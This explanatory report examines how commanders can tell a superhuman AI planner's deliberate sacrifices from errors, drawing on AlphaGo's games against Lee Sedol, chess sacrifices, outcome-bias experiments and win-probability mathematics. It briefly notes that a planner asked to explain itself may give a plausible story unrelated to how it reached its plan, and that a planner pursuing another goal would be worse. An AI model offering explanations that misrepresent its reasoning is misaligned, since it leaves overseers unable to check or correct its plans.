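# Superhuman plans that look like failures partway through execution

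## The same surprise can mean brilliance or error

A correct military plan can lose ground before it wins. It may give up troops on purpose, invite an attack, or take its losses early and make its gains late. A commander can ask a staff officer to explain such a plan, but if it comes from an artificial intelligence that plans better than anyone in the headquarters, there may be no explanation the commander could follow. It is then hard to tell whether a bad week in the field is part of the plan, bad luck, or a mistake that gets worse the longer the operation runs. The clearest recorded example of this difficulty comes from a board game, in which one program surprised experts in the same way twice within four days and was right only the first time.

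### Move 37 and move 79

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Players remove their opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls the larger area at the end wins. Most areas stay unfinished until late in the game, so it is hard to tell who is ahead. AlphaGo dealt with this by searching through possible continuations using two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own account of the program, one network selects moves and the other, the value network, predicts the winner. The value network's output amounts to a running percentage chance of victory.

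The first shock came at move 37 of game 2, when AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players often do this close to the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth line, which lets the opponent build solid territory underneath. Human players were taught that this gives away too much. In *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson collects the reactions of people watching. One commentator called the move unthinkable. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and was now a judge at the match, recalled his verdict: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." AlphaGo estimated that a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing there.

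Fan later changed his mind and said that the stone had made all of AlphaGo's earlier stones work together. Most commentary now treats it as the move that won the game. Later analysis broadly supports the move. KataGo, a newer Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played it, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But the move was not vindicated until late in the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, admitting that his team was not very confident near the end because the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning. AlphaGo's estimate climbed steadily through the second half, and Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind.

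Game 4 began in much the same way. AlphaGo, playing Black, built a large area in the centre, and at move 78 Lee played a stone in the middle of it. AlphaGo's replies looked strange. ZME Science (2016) reported that the commentators saw several moves they would normally have called mistakes, but they held back from saying so because AlphaGo's earlier odd moves had led to wins.

This time the moves were bad. Hassabis announced that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79, its next turn. Its delay in detecting the mistake matters more than the mistake itself. Hassabis, quoted by NPR (2016), said the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. For eight moves, four of them its own, the program was in serious trouble while its own estimates showed it comfortably ahead. It never recovered, and it resigned.

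Garlock (2016) reported the next day, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match, had reviewed the game and become convinced that Lee's celebrated move did not actually work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo missed a good reply, and its 70% estimate may have been roughly fair until it chose move 79. Near the end of the game, when it already estimated that it was losing, AlphaGo played more odd moves that threw away points. Those looked like a beaten player's desperate moves, and they are much easier to recognise than a confident error at move 79.

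### When a whole group dies

Game 5 is a closer parallel to war, because this time AlphaGo visibly lost something. At moves 58 and 59 it made an exchange that killed an entire group of its own stones. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary for DeepMind, Fan recalls wondering whether this was another critical blunder. He then checked AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning and found that it had hardly changed. The dead stones still had some use, because they undid a defence that Lee would otherwise have had elsewhere. By move 68 the estimate had passed 70%, by move 90 it was 84%, and AlphaGo won after 280 moves.

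*Material* is what an observer can count at a glance, such as stones or chess pieces on a board, or troops, ships and ground held in war. *Value* is the chance of winning from the current position, given who will carry out the rest of the plan. In game 5, AlphaGo's material dropped sharply but its value, as far as anyone can tell, did not. That does not make the exchange good play. Fan himself called the choice of move foolish and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game immediately. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, left open whether an apparent mistake in AlphaGo's early play that game was actually a creative new move.

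Fan took comfort from the steady number, which was reasonable because he was looking back at a finished game. During play it would have been weak reassurance, since the number had also held steady for eight moves after a fatal error in game 4. The program reports a *value estimate*, its own figure for the value, and this estimate can be wrong. Someone watching the display just after move 79 of game 4 or move 59 of game 5 would have seen a baffling choice and a steady percentage both times. Only later play showed which percentage to believe.

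### From the Go board to the headquarters

In Seoul, DeepMind researcher Aja Huang put each stone where AlphaGo indicated, and nobody had to decide whether to trust the program. Simpson points out that a commander's position is different. The *planner*, the AI system that produced the plan and can revise it during execution, proposes a *course of action*, the military term for one candidate plan. The commander can adopt, change or reject it, and is responsible for the result.

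If an officer with a veto over AlphaGo's moves had followed the best expert opinion in the room, they would have blocked move 37, which won the game. Three days later, more reluctant to intervene after that mistake, the officer would have allowed move 79, which was an error. The experts could not have helped the officer tell the two moves apart, because they reacted to both in much the same way, and they were slower to object to move 79 because they had been wrong about move 37.

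In Simpson's military example, a planner recommends sending a main battle tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry on foot. The planner may have good reasons. Its intelligence shows almost no enemy infantry in the nearby streets, and the tank's speed and firepower will decide the fight for a bridge on the far side. The commander may see none of this, only a tank going where tanks are often destroyed. Simpson attributes a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to ignoring this doctrine. If the first tank burns, the loss is equally consistent with a sound plan that always carried some risk and with a planner that has misread the town.

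Soldiers were arguing about this within about two years of the Seoul match. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* describes a conference at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, on what to do with a strategy too complex for humans to understand. One expert said a program might well print a proof that its plan was the best available, but the proof would be a search tree too large for any person to look through. Another participant asked at what point an officer should stop trying to understand and just "hit the I-believe button". The argument for pressing it was that an army that refuses every plan it cannot follow will sooner or later meet an enemy that accepts such plans. One reason to hesitate was that an officer who approves plans without understanding them may not really be in command.

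Simpson later called the phenomenon "unpredictable brilliance". He considers Move 37 brilliant because it proved decisive, and unpredictable because a human would almost never have chosen it and even the people watching did not see what it would do. He expects military planning systems to behave the same way, producing courses of action that sometimes look wasteful and sometimes dangerous, and he expects the largest advantage to come from exactly those cases. He also argues that commanders would have a duty to comply with a system known to outperform them.

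One weakness of the term is that nobody can apply it until the result is known. When played, move 79 was about as baffling as move 37. Simpson concedes that nobody can know beforehand whether a surprising course of action is really better than what a human would have chosen.

Andrew Hill, one of the organisers of the War College conference, returned to the subject in *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), written with Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command. The usual worry about military AI is that machines will carry out human orders without supervision, but Hill and Blair consider commanders who carry out a machine's plan. They argue that advanced systems will out-think human strategists in some domains, because the systems can find patterns across enormous records and practise against themselves unhindered by human habits. They add that the more creative a plan is, the less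 of it a commander will understand at the time. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, since it can produce a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached the plan. They propose checking independent systems against one another and building trust on experience. Their historical parallel is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses Grant cut himself off from his supply lines and took the city, though his subordinate William Sherman had expected disaster.

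If Hill and Blair are right that creativity and comprehensibility trade off against each other, brilliant plans will tend to baffle observers. That doesn't imply that baffling plans tend to be brilliant, which is what a commander needs to know. How often a baffling plan is a good one depends on how often the planner makes baffling mistakes. Vicksburg and move 37 can't be used to estimate that rate, since writers choose them as examples because they succeeded. In Game 4, played the same week as move 37, the same program's baffling play was a sign that something had gone wrong.

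A planner can be wrong even when it is pursuing the right goal. AlphaGo was playing to win when it made move 79, but it was wrong about how to do so. From here on, this report assumes that the planner is trying to achieve the commander's aim and considers only whether its plan is right. A planner with some other goal would raise a different and in some ways worse problem, because an apparent setback might be a success for somebody else.

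The assumption also requires the commander to have stated the aim properly. Simpson notes that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and gave no weight to the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. That does no harm in Go. But a general who wants to win and bring most of the army home has a different aim from a planner that optimises only for victory, so the two will disagree about many plans even when neither has made a mistake.

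### What AI does in headquarters in late 2026

Militaries have adopted AI quickly, though mostly for staff work. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability. Headquarters have used Maven in exercises to track the situation and support the decision cycle, with about 550 people working on it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational data and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets.

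*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute and scored 97% for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. It cautions that the vendor had cleaned up the data and translated the written material before giving its software the problem, and that the experiment was a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

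A larger reservation is that the score measured whether a plan was "viable," meaning roughly that it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. It did not measure the plan's chance of beating an enemy who fights back. Judging viability is closer to checking whether a Go move is legal, which would not distinguish the brilliant move 37 from the mistaken move 79.

Some people at the War College doubt that superhuman planners are close. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes experiments there in which language models were unreliable at calculation, geographic reasoning and remembering things over long stretches. In one war game in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a military system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for an initial plan. The plan looked fine but ignored limits on resources. The team found the flaw half an hour into play, and one member still defended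 the plan because "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in August 2026 the Pentagon gave its workforce much newer models through a service named ChatGPT Mil, so the findings on calculation and memory may well be out of date. The finding about the team member's deference probably still holds, because it concerns people. Unlike in Seoul, the plan looked sensible but was bad, and the humans caught it because they understood the problem well enough to see what was missing. They could not count on doing so with a planner far above their level.

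None of these accounts describes a command that has run a campaign on a plan its own officers could not understand. No public case appears to exist, though a secret one would not show up in print. *Strategy and AI*, published on 3 December 2026, still treats it as an open question whether machines can exercise strategic judgement at all. For now, the evidence on how such a campaign would look from the inside has to come from games, where analysts can replay every move, and from human commanders whose own side thought they had blundered.

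## What separates a sacrifice, a gambit, a feint and a delayed payoff from a mistake

A useful definition of a sacrifice has to distinguish it from a blunder at the time of the loss. People tend to choose between the two words by whether the side that took the loss went on to win, but a commander in the middle of an operation doesn't know that yet.

A *sacrifice* is a loss that the planner accepts because it expects this to raise or preserve the chance of winning. A *gambit* is a sacrifice offered early in return for position, time or initiative, and the opponent may decline it. A *feint* works by making the enemy misread it, and it involves real contact and often losses. A *delayed payoff* is a plan whose losses come before its gains, and it doesn't require deception. For example, an air force might lose bombers for three weeks while it destroys radar stations so that it can fly freely in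 the fourth.

An *error* is a decision that lowers the true chance of winning compared with an available alternative, whatever the planner intended. The other four terms describe what the planner is trying to do, so a single decision can be both a sacrifice and an error.

The terms overlap in other ways too. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Japan used its aircraft carriers as bait, which made them both a sacrifice and a deception. The table compares typical cases.

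| | Sacrifice | Gambit | Feint | Delayed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the planner give up? | Any material: troops, ships, ground | A limited amount, early on | Time, supplies and some casualties, usually in a small part of the force | Time and resources, sometimes lives, at the start |
| What does it buy? | A better chance of winning, or protection for the existing one | Position, time or initiative | An enemy reaction in the wrong place or at the wrong time | Strength or access that only becomes usable later |
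| Must the enemy misread it? | No | No, though it helps if they misjudge the offer | Yes | No |
| Can the enemy decline? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, by not reacting | There is no offer to decline, but they can interfere |
| When is the return due? | Anywhere from the next move to no fixed date | Before the opponent catches up | When the main action begins | Late, often on a date the plan can state |
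| Can the loss be reversed? | Ground sometimes, lives and ships never | Rarely, once the opponent accepts | The force can break off, but its casualties are permanent | Only the part not yet spent |

### Returns that can be calculated and returns that cannot

In *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, written in the mid-1930s, the grandmaster Rudolf Spielmann (2015) divides sacrifices into sham and real ones. In a sham sacrifice, the player gives up material for a definable time, then wins it back with some advantage, or gives checkmate, through a series of forced moves. The player has foreseen all this and runs no risk, so Spielmann considers it "an advantageous business deal" rather than a sacrifice. In a real sacrifice, the player cannot calculate the consequences accurately and has to rely on judgement. If the hoped-for advantages don't arrive, the player will probably lose the game because of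 the missing material.

His example of a sham sacrifice takes five moves. After three ordinary moves each, White's knight captures a pawn that a black knight is defending, and Black takes the white knight. White then pushes a pawn that attacks a black knight and bishop at the same time. Black cannot save both, so White gets the piece back almost immediately and stands a little better than before.

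His example of a real sacrifice is the Muzio Gambit, where a black pawn attacks a white knight on the fourth move. White castles and lets Black take the knight. In return, White brings the remaining pieces into play unusually fast. Nobody can predict which move will turn this extra speed into a won game, and against good defence it may never happen.

Only a real sacrifice creates the commander's problem. With a sham sacrifice, the planner can write down that the enemy will take the bridge on Tuesday, have to send its vanguard across, and lose both by Friday. The staff can check this sequence beforehand if they can follow it, or otherwise wait until Friday to see whether it worked. A real sacrifice has no date by which the result should be clear. The bridge is gone, the compensation is something like "better position", and the results may look the same for weeks whether the planner was right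 or wrong.

Whether a sacrifice is a calculated exchange or a gamble depends on how far ahead the player can calculate. A superhuman planner might be able to calculate all forty steps of a plan that the general who has to approve it must take on faith. A stated date for the result is then very useful, because the general can check the result on that date without following the forty steps. But war has few forced moves, since enemies have choices that nobody can see, weather intervenes, and units get lost. Most military sacrifices are therefore probably gambles even for a planner far better than any human.

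Spielmann also distinguishes active offers, which the opponent must accept, from passive ones, which the opponent can refuse. The Allgaier Gambit contains both within two moves. White first leaves a knight where a pawn can attack it, and Black can safely ignore the offer. If Black attacks the knight, the knight captures a pawn next to the black king, and Black has to take it. Spielmann considers the active kind by far the more powerful. The military counterpart of a passive offer is a plan that depends on the enemy attacking a weak point. If the enemy doesn't attack it, the plan gains or loses little, and the commander needs to know what the planner intends to do next.

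### Feints, demonstrations and retreats

The U.S. Army's deception manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), defines a feint as an offensive action that makes contact with the enemy to deceive them about where or when the main attack will come. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers any bluff. A *demonstration* is a similar show of force without contact, in an area where the commander is not seeking a decisive result. According to The Lightning Press' *Special Purpose Attacks*, a commercial guide to Army tactics, a commander limits losses in a feint by giving the force an objective of limited size or scope and having it avoid decisive engagement, though it still exchanges direct fire with the enemy.

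Planners expect some casualties in a feint, but a demonstration force that takes heavy casualties has ended up in a fight that the plan did not call for.

A sound feint can look like repeated failure. According to a U.S. Army manual, a series of feints in one area can condition the enemy to react badly when the main attack comes there. Three attacks that stall in front of the same ridge might therefore be deliberate feints or real failures. Under the manual, a deception plan must aim at a specific enemy decision, not just a belief, and planners must choose signs that would show whether the enemy has been deceived. A real feint should therefore leave a record from before the fighting, which matters because commanders sometimes call a failed attack a feint afterwards.

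The Army's definition of a feint covers only offensive actions, so it leaves out the feigned retreat, which is a feint in the broader sense used here. Troops make contact and then run, hoping the enemy will break formation to chase them. Norman cavalry did this at Hastings in 1066, according to the usual account. The trick works only if the enemy believes the retreat is real, and it fails if the enemy stays put. It is also risky, because a pretended flight under pressure can turn into a real one.

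A delaying withdrawal looks similar from a distance but needs no deception. The force gives up ground slowly to gain time. The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) classifies it as a defensive operation. The enemy can understand the plan fully and still have no good response, since advancing is slow and brings losses, while stopping gives the withdrawing force time without it having to give up more ground. In the scheme above, it is a delayed payoff achieved by sacrificing ground.

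An economy-of-force sector is a stretch of front that a commander holds with as few troops as possible so that others can concentrate elsewhere. The commander accepts a serious risk of losing ground there in the hope of a gain in another place, possibly on the same day. Spielmann's closest equivalent is the decoy sacrifice, where a player lets the opponent take material on one side of the board in order to attack undisturbed on the other. An officer in the thinly held sector may see only setbacks even when the operation as a whole is going well.

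### Losses that only resemble a sacrifice

People will die in any serious plan for taking a defended town. This expected attrition is not a sacrifice, because no reasonable alternative plan would have avoided it and the deaths don't bring any particular advantage. If fewer people die than estimated, the plan has gone better. A loss is a *forecast loss* if the planner states its size and timing in advance. Both attrition and sacrifices can be forecast losses. A correct forecast shows that the planner saw the loss coming, but not that the loss was worth taking.

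Bad luck can also set back a sound plan. Suppose an advance depends on crossing a river that floods one week in ten at that time of year, and it floods. The planner accepted the risk but did not choose the loss, and if every alternative had worse odds, it made no error. But one flood is little evidence of whether the planner judged the risk correctly, because a planner that had badly underestimated the chance of flooding would have left a battalion stranded in the same place.

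An error may do no visible harm at the time, as with AlphaGo's move 79. A military position that collapses on Thursday may already have been lost on Monday, and officers who investigate only Thursday's decisions can easily find each one reasonable.

Those reasonable decisions may include a salvage operation, which makes the best of an earlier error. Suppose a mistake cuts a plan's chance of success from 70% to 40%, and the planner then abandons a brigade to save the rest of the force, raising the chance to 45%. The sacrifice is sound because it improves on 40%, but it is also a sign that things have gone badly wrong since the operation began. Spielmann makes the same point about chess, where even a correct temporary sacrifice may barely save the game, or only prolong it, if the position was already bad.

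Of the mistakes that resemble a sacrifice, this one is the most likely to fool a careful commander. A planner can truthfully report that abandoning the brigade is the best option available whether the campaign is going well or collapsing, so the commander also needs to know what the planner thought the chances of success were last week.

### Three hard cases

In Gothenburg in August 1920, Spielmann offered his queen in a King's Gambit against Jorgen Moeller. *Queen Sacrifice Pointers by Spielmann* (2023), a blog post analyzing the game with modern chess engines, calls the move that prepared the offer "technically a bad mistake". Moeller could have declined the queen and stayed clearly ahead, but he took it, which left Spielmann a pawn down with a bishop and a knight for the queen. Spielmann's rule was that a real queen sacrifice needs at least two minor pieces and two pawns in return.

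He had a plan for winning pawns back, and it worked, but Moeller could have kept the game level with a capture on move 16. Moeller missed it, opened up the position three moves later, lost his queen, and resigned on move 28.

The gambit was unsound by the engines' standard, but it worked against Moeller, who was human. According to Keene (2013), in *Sacrificial rite*, Spielmann thought that the power of a sacrifice lay less in its soundness than in its ability to daze and confuse the opponent. He had a point, because an offer that loses to perfect defence may still give a player the best chance against a particular opponent. But Moeller's collapse doesn't show on its own that the gambit was a good choice. Spielmann would have needed some reason beforehand to think that opponents like Moeller go wrong often enough. A superhuman planner might have that sort of evidence about an enemy general.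 Without it, a plan that needs the enemy to blunder is a bad plan, even if it sometimes succeeds.

The opposite case is a sound sacrifice that loses. Suppose holding a ridge gives an army a 60% chance of winning the campaign and giving it up gives 75%. Giving up the ridge is the right decision, and it is still right if the army loses, which will happen one time in four. Real campaigns rarely provide a clean example because nobody can rerun them to check the odds.

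Some losses turn out to be useful even though nobody intended them. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft bound for Cologne got lost and made a forced landing in Belgium. Officers on board were carrying secret plans for attacking Belgium and Holland, which they tried and failed to burn. According to the U.S. Army, the Belgians decided that the papers were a plant, reasoning that the Germans could not be so careless. If so, the accident had the effect of a deception, but it would be odd to call it one or to give the pilot any credit.

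These cases suggest that intention makes a loss a sacrifice, and soundness determines whether the sacrifice was good. The outcome determines neither, although it can be evidence about soundness.

The most practical test of whether a machine intended a loss is probably whether its forecast before the decision included that loss. When AlphaGo killed a whole group of its own stones in its fifth game, a log of the continuations it expected could in principle have shown whether it had predicted the loss, even without an explanation from the program.

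A commander should take only limited comfort from hearing that the planner meant to lose a brigade. It means the loss didn't surprise the planner, which is somewhat reassuring. But the planner may have been wrong about what the loss would achieve, in which case the sacrifice was a mistake even though it was deliberate.

### Judging the decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988) tested this with 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of their cases, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

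On those figures the decision looks good. The man can expect about ten more years without surgery. Surgery gives him a 92% chance of about fifteen years, most of them without the pain, for an average of 13.8. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and the average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*, which means letting the result affect how we judge a decision in a way unrelated to the decision's quality.

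The same students rated both versions, spaced well apart. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which should have made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something more. To rule this out, a later experiment by Baron and Hershey used money and a fair roulette wheel. In one version, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated his decision to gamble on a scale from 30 to −30. They gave it 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing, even though giving up the certain $200 was a reasonable sacrifice in both cases.

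The outcome of the rejected option also affected the ratings. When the man kept the $200 instead of gambling, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid out. A commander who calls off a planner's operation could likewise be judged more harshly if people later learn that it would have worked.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. It made almost no difference after a success whether the patient or the physician had made the decision, but after a failure participants judged the physician more harshly, at 0.45 against 0.90 for the patient. If that carries over to war,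 a planner that decides on other people's behalf will be judged more harshly for bad luck than the commander would be. That is far from certain, since the replication used a single medical scenario. Only 44 participants thought outcomes should be left out of the judgement, so the students' answer in 1988 may not be typical.

Commanders should still consider results. The experiments gave participants all the relevant odds, so they could learn nothing more from the outcome. Baron and Hershey say explicitly that this changes when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A bad outcome is then reasonable evidence of a bad decision, though far from proof. Over a run of similar decisions, commanders can also use outcomes to correct their estimates of the odds, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually shows how many are red.

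A commander with an opaque planner usually has little besides results to judge it by. If the planner predicted that a third of such attacks would fail, and the commander has good reason to trust that figure, one failed attack should hardly change the commander's confidence in the planner. If it gave no figure, the failed attack is some of the only evidence the commander has.

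## Visible losses and the real chance of winning

A commander has to make decisions before the result of an operation is known. Those decisions depend on the true chance of winning from the present position, but the commander has only a count of losses and, if the planner reports one, an estimate of that chance. Each of the three can change without the others, and many arguments about whether a plan is failing are about which of them has worsened.

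### Material, estimate and true value

Suppose a planner gives a campaign a 70% chance of success, and a week later the army loses a ridge and 400 soldiers. The loss reduces material, but its effect on the other two quantities depends on why the army lost the ridge.

| | Material | Planner's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sacrifice | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Bad luck | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |
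| Recognised error | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |
| Unrecognised error | May fall | Holds | Falls |
| False alarm | May fall | Falls | Holds |

Bad luck and a recognised error differ only in timing. When a river floods, the plan's true value and the planner's estimate of it fall together. When the planner makes an error, the true value falls as soon as it decides, but the estimate falls only when the planner notices, which may be days later.

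If the planner hasn't noticed that its plan is failing, the staff see a lost ridge and a steady 70% estimated chance of winning, just as they would in a sound sacrifice. AlphaGo played eight moves of its fourth game against Lee Sedol without noticing that its position had worsened. The opposite problem is a false alarm, in which the planner loses confidence in a plan that is still good.

A good sacrifice doesn't raise the true value of a position. Lichess, a free chess website, explains that in a chess engine's evaluation, a move can keep a player's winning chances or reduce them, but never increase them. If a strong move is available, the position was already good before anyone played it. In the earlier example, an army had a 60% chance of winning if it held a ridge and 75% if it gave the ridge up. The position was therefore worth 75% all along to a side that would give the ridge up. The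 sacrifice only avoids losing 15 points, so a commander should expect to see a steady percentage at most during the battle.

### Why counting losses usually works

Material is usually a good guide, even to superhuman play. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) took 10,000 positions from its games and fitted an evaluation that counted only pieces. With a pawn worth 1, a knight came out at 3.05, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5, close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn.

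But these are averages over many positions, and a stronger player relies on more than the material count. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that material predicted the program's value estimates early in training, and that subtler factors such as king safety and piece mobility emerged later. Chess engines traditionally measured an advantage in pawns, but according to the FAQ for Stockfish, a leading engine, its neural network made the evaluation much less tied to material. So its developers changed the unit, and an advantage of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, whether or not either side is a pawn ahead.

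Counting visible losses is a poor way to estimate the chance of winning when the losses are deliberate, because a competent planner sacrifices a brigade only when it judges that the brigade matters less than it appears to. An officer who has learned over thirty years that losing a brigade means losing the battle may be right about nearly every brigade an army has lost. But that experience is a poor guide to the few brigades a planner chose to lose, because the planner chose them as exceptions to that rule.

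This selection also makes the planner's estimate less trustworthy, because a planner that compares thousands of plans and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overrated. When a loss is deliberate, the commander should therefore give less weight to casualties as a sign of failure, and also be a little suspicious of the planner's estimated chance of winning.

### What surprises the planner

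Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has a precise measure of what a planner did not expect. It starts from a *value function*, V, which gives for each situation the total reward the program can expect from then on if it keeps acting in a particular way. If the only reward is 1 for winning the war and 0 for losing it, V is the chance of winning. After each step, the program can compare what it expected with what it got:

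temporal-difference error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the estimate before the step and V(next) is the estimate after it. The term r is any reward or penalty that arrived in between. The discount γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If victory is worth as much in March as in January, γ is 1 and drops out.

A loss that the planner expected produces no error. Suppose the planner scores a victory as 1 and subtracts 0.05 for each battalion lost, because the commander wants to bring the army home. It estimates a 75% chance of winning and plans to lose one battalion on Thursday, so before Thursday its value estimate V is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. On Thursday the enemy destroys the battalion. The planner receives the penalty (r = −0.05), and V rises to 0.75 because the penalty is no longer in the future. The error is −0.05 + 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.

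Now suppose the planner did not intend to lose the battalion, and its loss, with the same casualties as before, opens a gap in the line. V falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so the error is −0.05 + 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.20.

If the planner cares only about victory, r is zero until the end, and the error is simply the change in its percentage.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the idea with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the forecast to 40 minutes, a quick run on the highway cuts it to 35, a slow truck puts it back to 40, and it reaches 43 when the driver turns onto their home street. The trip takes 43 minutes. The errors, which are the changes from one forecast to the next, are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, the amount by which the first forecast was wrong. The fifteen minutes on the highway didn't raise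 the forecast, because the driver had already allowed slightly more time for that stretch.

The same sum applies to a campaign, as long as the planner doesn't change its value function partway through. If the planner starts with an estimated 70% chance of winning and the army loses the war, the errors must add up to −0.70. If the planner doesn't notice a mistake at first, its estimate drops later instead. In AlphaGo's fourth game, most of the drop came from move 87 onwards, when it was probably too late to save the game.

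Bad luck does produce an error, and a planner can reasonably be surprised by it. The river crossing described earlier floods one week in ten. If the river stays low, the chance of winning rises to 75%; if it floods, the chance drops to 25%. The planner should therefore start at 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. A flood then gives an error of −45 percentage points, and a dry week gives +5. Over many weeks the errors cancel out, because there are nine dry weeks for each flood.

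A forecast is a *martingale* if the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present one. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) describes a cricket model that has this property by construction. The model calculates a team's chance of winning from the balls left, the wickets in hand and the runs still needed, working backwards from the end of the match. A computer check confirmed the property to nine decimal places.

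That precision shows only that the model is internally consistent. Its output would be just as precise if its figures for how often batsmen get out were badly wrong. The temporal-difference error has the same weakness, because the planner produces both V(now) and V(next). An error near zero means that the latest step matched the planner's expectations, which may continue for some time even if the planner has misjudged the whole front.

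### How often winning plans get into real trouble

The good plans described so far lost only material. During a good plan, a side's true chance of winning can also fall a long way before the side wins. This happens more often than people tend to expect, and two assumptions make it possible to calculate how often.

The first assumption is that the forecasts are *calibrated* throughout, meaning that whenever the planner gives a 70% chance of winning, given everything it knows, the army goes on to win 70% of the time. The second is that the forecast moves gradually, so a fall from 80% to 40% passes through every value in between. Let p be the chance of winning at the start and x be some lower chance. We can find the share of eventual wins in which the forecast fell to x at some point by following 100 campaigns, with p = 80% and x = 50%.

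1. A lost campaign ends at 0%, so its forecast must have passed through 50% on the way down. Any campaign that never touches 50% is therefore a win.
2. Call the share of campaigns that touch 50% at some point h. Because the forecasts are calibrated, half of these go on to win. In general the fraction is x.
3. All the wins together must make up p. That gives (1 − h) + xh = p, so h = (1 − p)/(1 − x). Here h is 0.2/0.5, or 40 campaigns in 100.
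4. The wins that touched x are x × h = x(1 − p)/(1 − x). Here that is 20 campaigns.
5. Dividing by the total share of wins, p, gives the answer: x(1 − p)/(p(1 − x)). Here it is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

So in a quarter of its victories, the side's chance of winning falls to 50% at some point. In about 11%, it falls to 30%.

| Chance at the start | Wins that fell to 50% | Wins that fell to 30% | Wins that fell to 10% |
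|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 29% | 7% |
| 80% | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| 90% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

The derivation does not depend on the kind of contest. *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) derives similar averages for contests with many competitors, also without using any details of how the contest works. The formula for dips mirrors one that *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) proves for the highest chance of winning that a losing team ever had.

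The 11% is the share of eventual victories that looked bad at some point, not the chance of winning once an operation looks bad. If a calibrated planner now reports 30%, the commander has a 30% chance of winning. In the example, a commander who called off every operation that fell to 50% would cancel 20 that would have succeeded and 20 that would have failed.

The second assumption rarely holds in war, where a single report can make the forecast jump. Suppose the whole campaign turns on one battle, and the forecast goes straight from 80% to either 100% or 0%. Then the forecast never dips before a victory, although the formula gives 25% as the share of victories with a dip. In less extreme cases, the forecast skips past 50% and lands lower. If it lands at 40% on average, replacing 50% with 40% in the formula gives the correct share, about 17%. The formula is therefore an upper bound when the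 forecast can jump, as Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also prove.

The first assumption can also fail. Researchers tested it on the live winning chances that the broadcaster ESPN published for American football and basketball games from 2018 to 2024. In one of these games, in November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 in the third quarter and ESPN gave them a 96.9% chance of winning, but they lost 112–118. If the forecasts were calibrated, the losing team should have had at least that high a chance at some point in about 3% of games.

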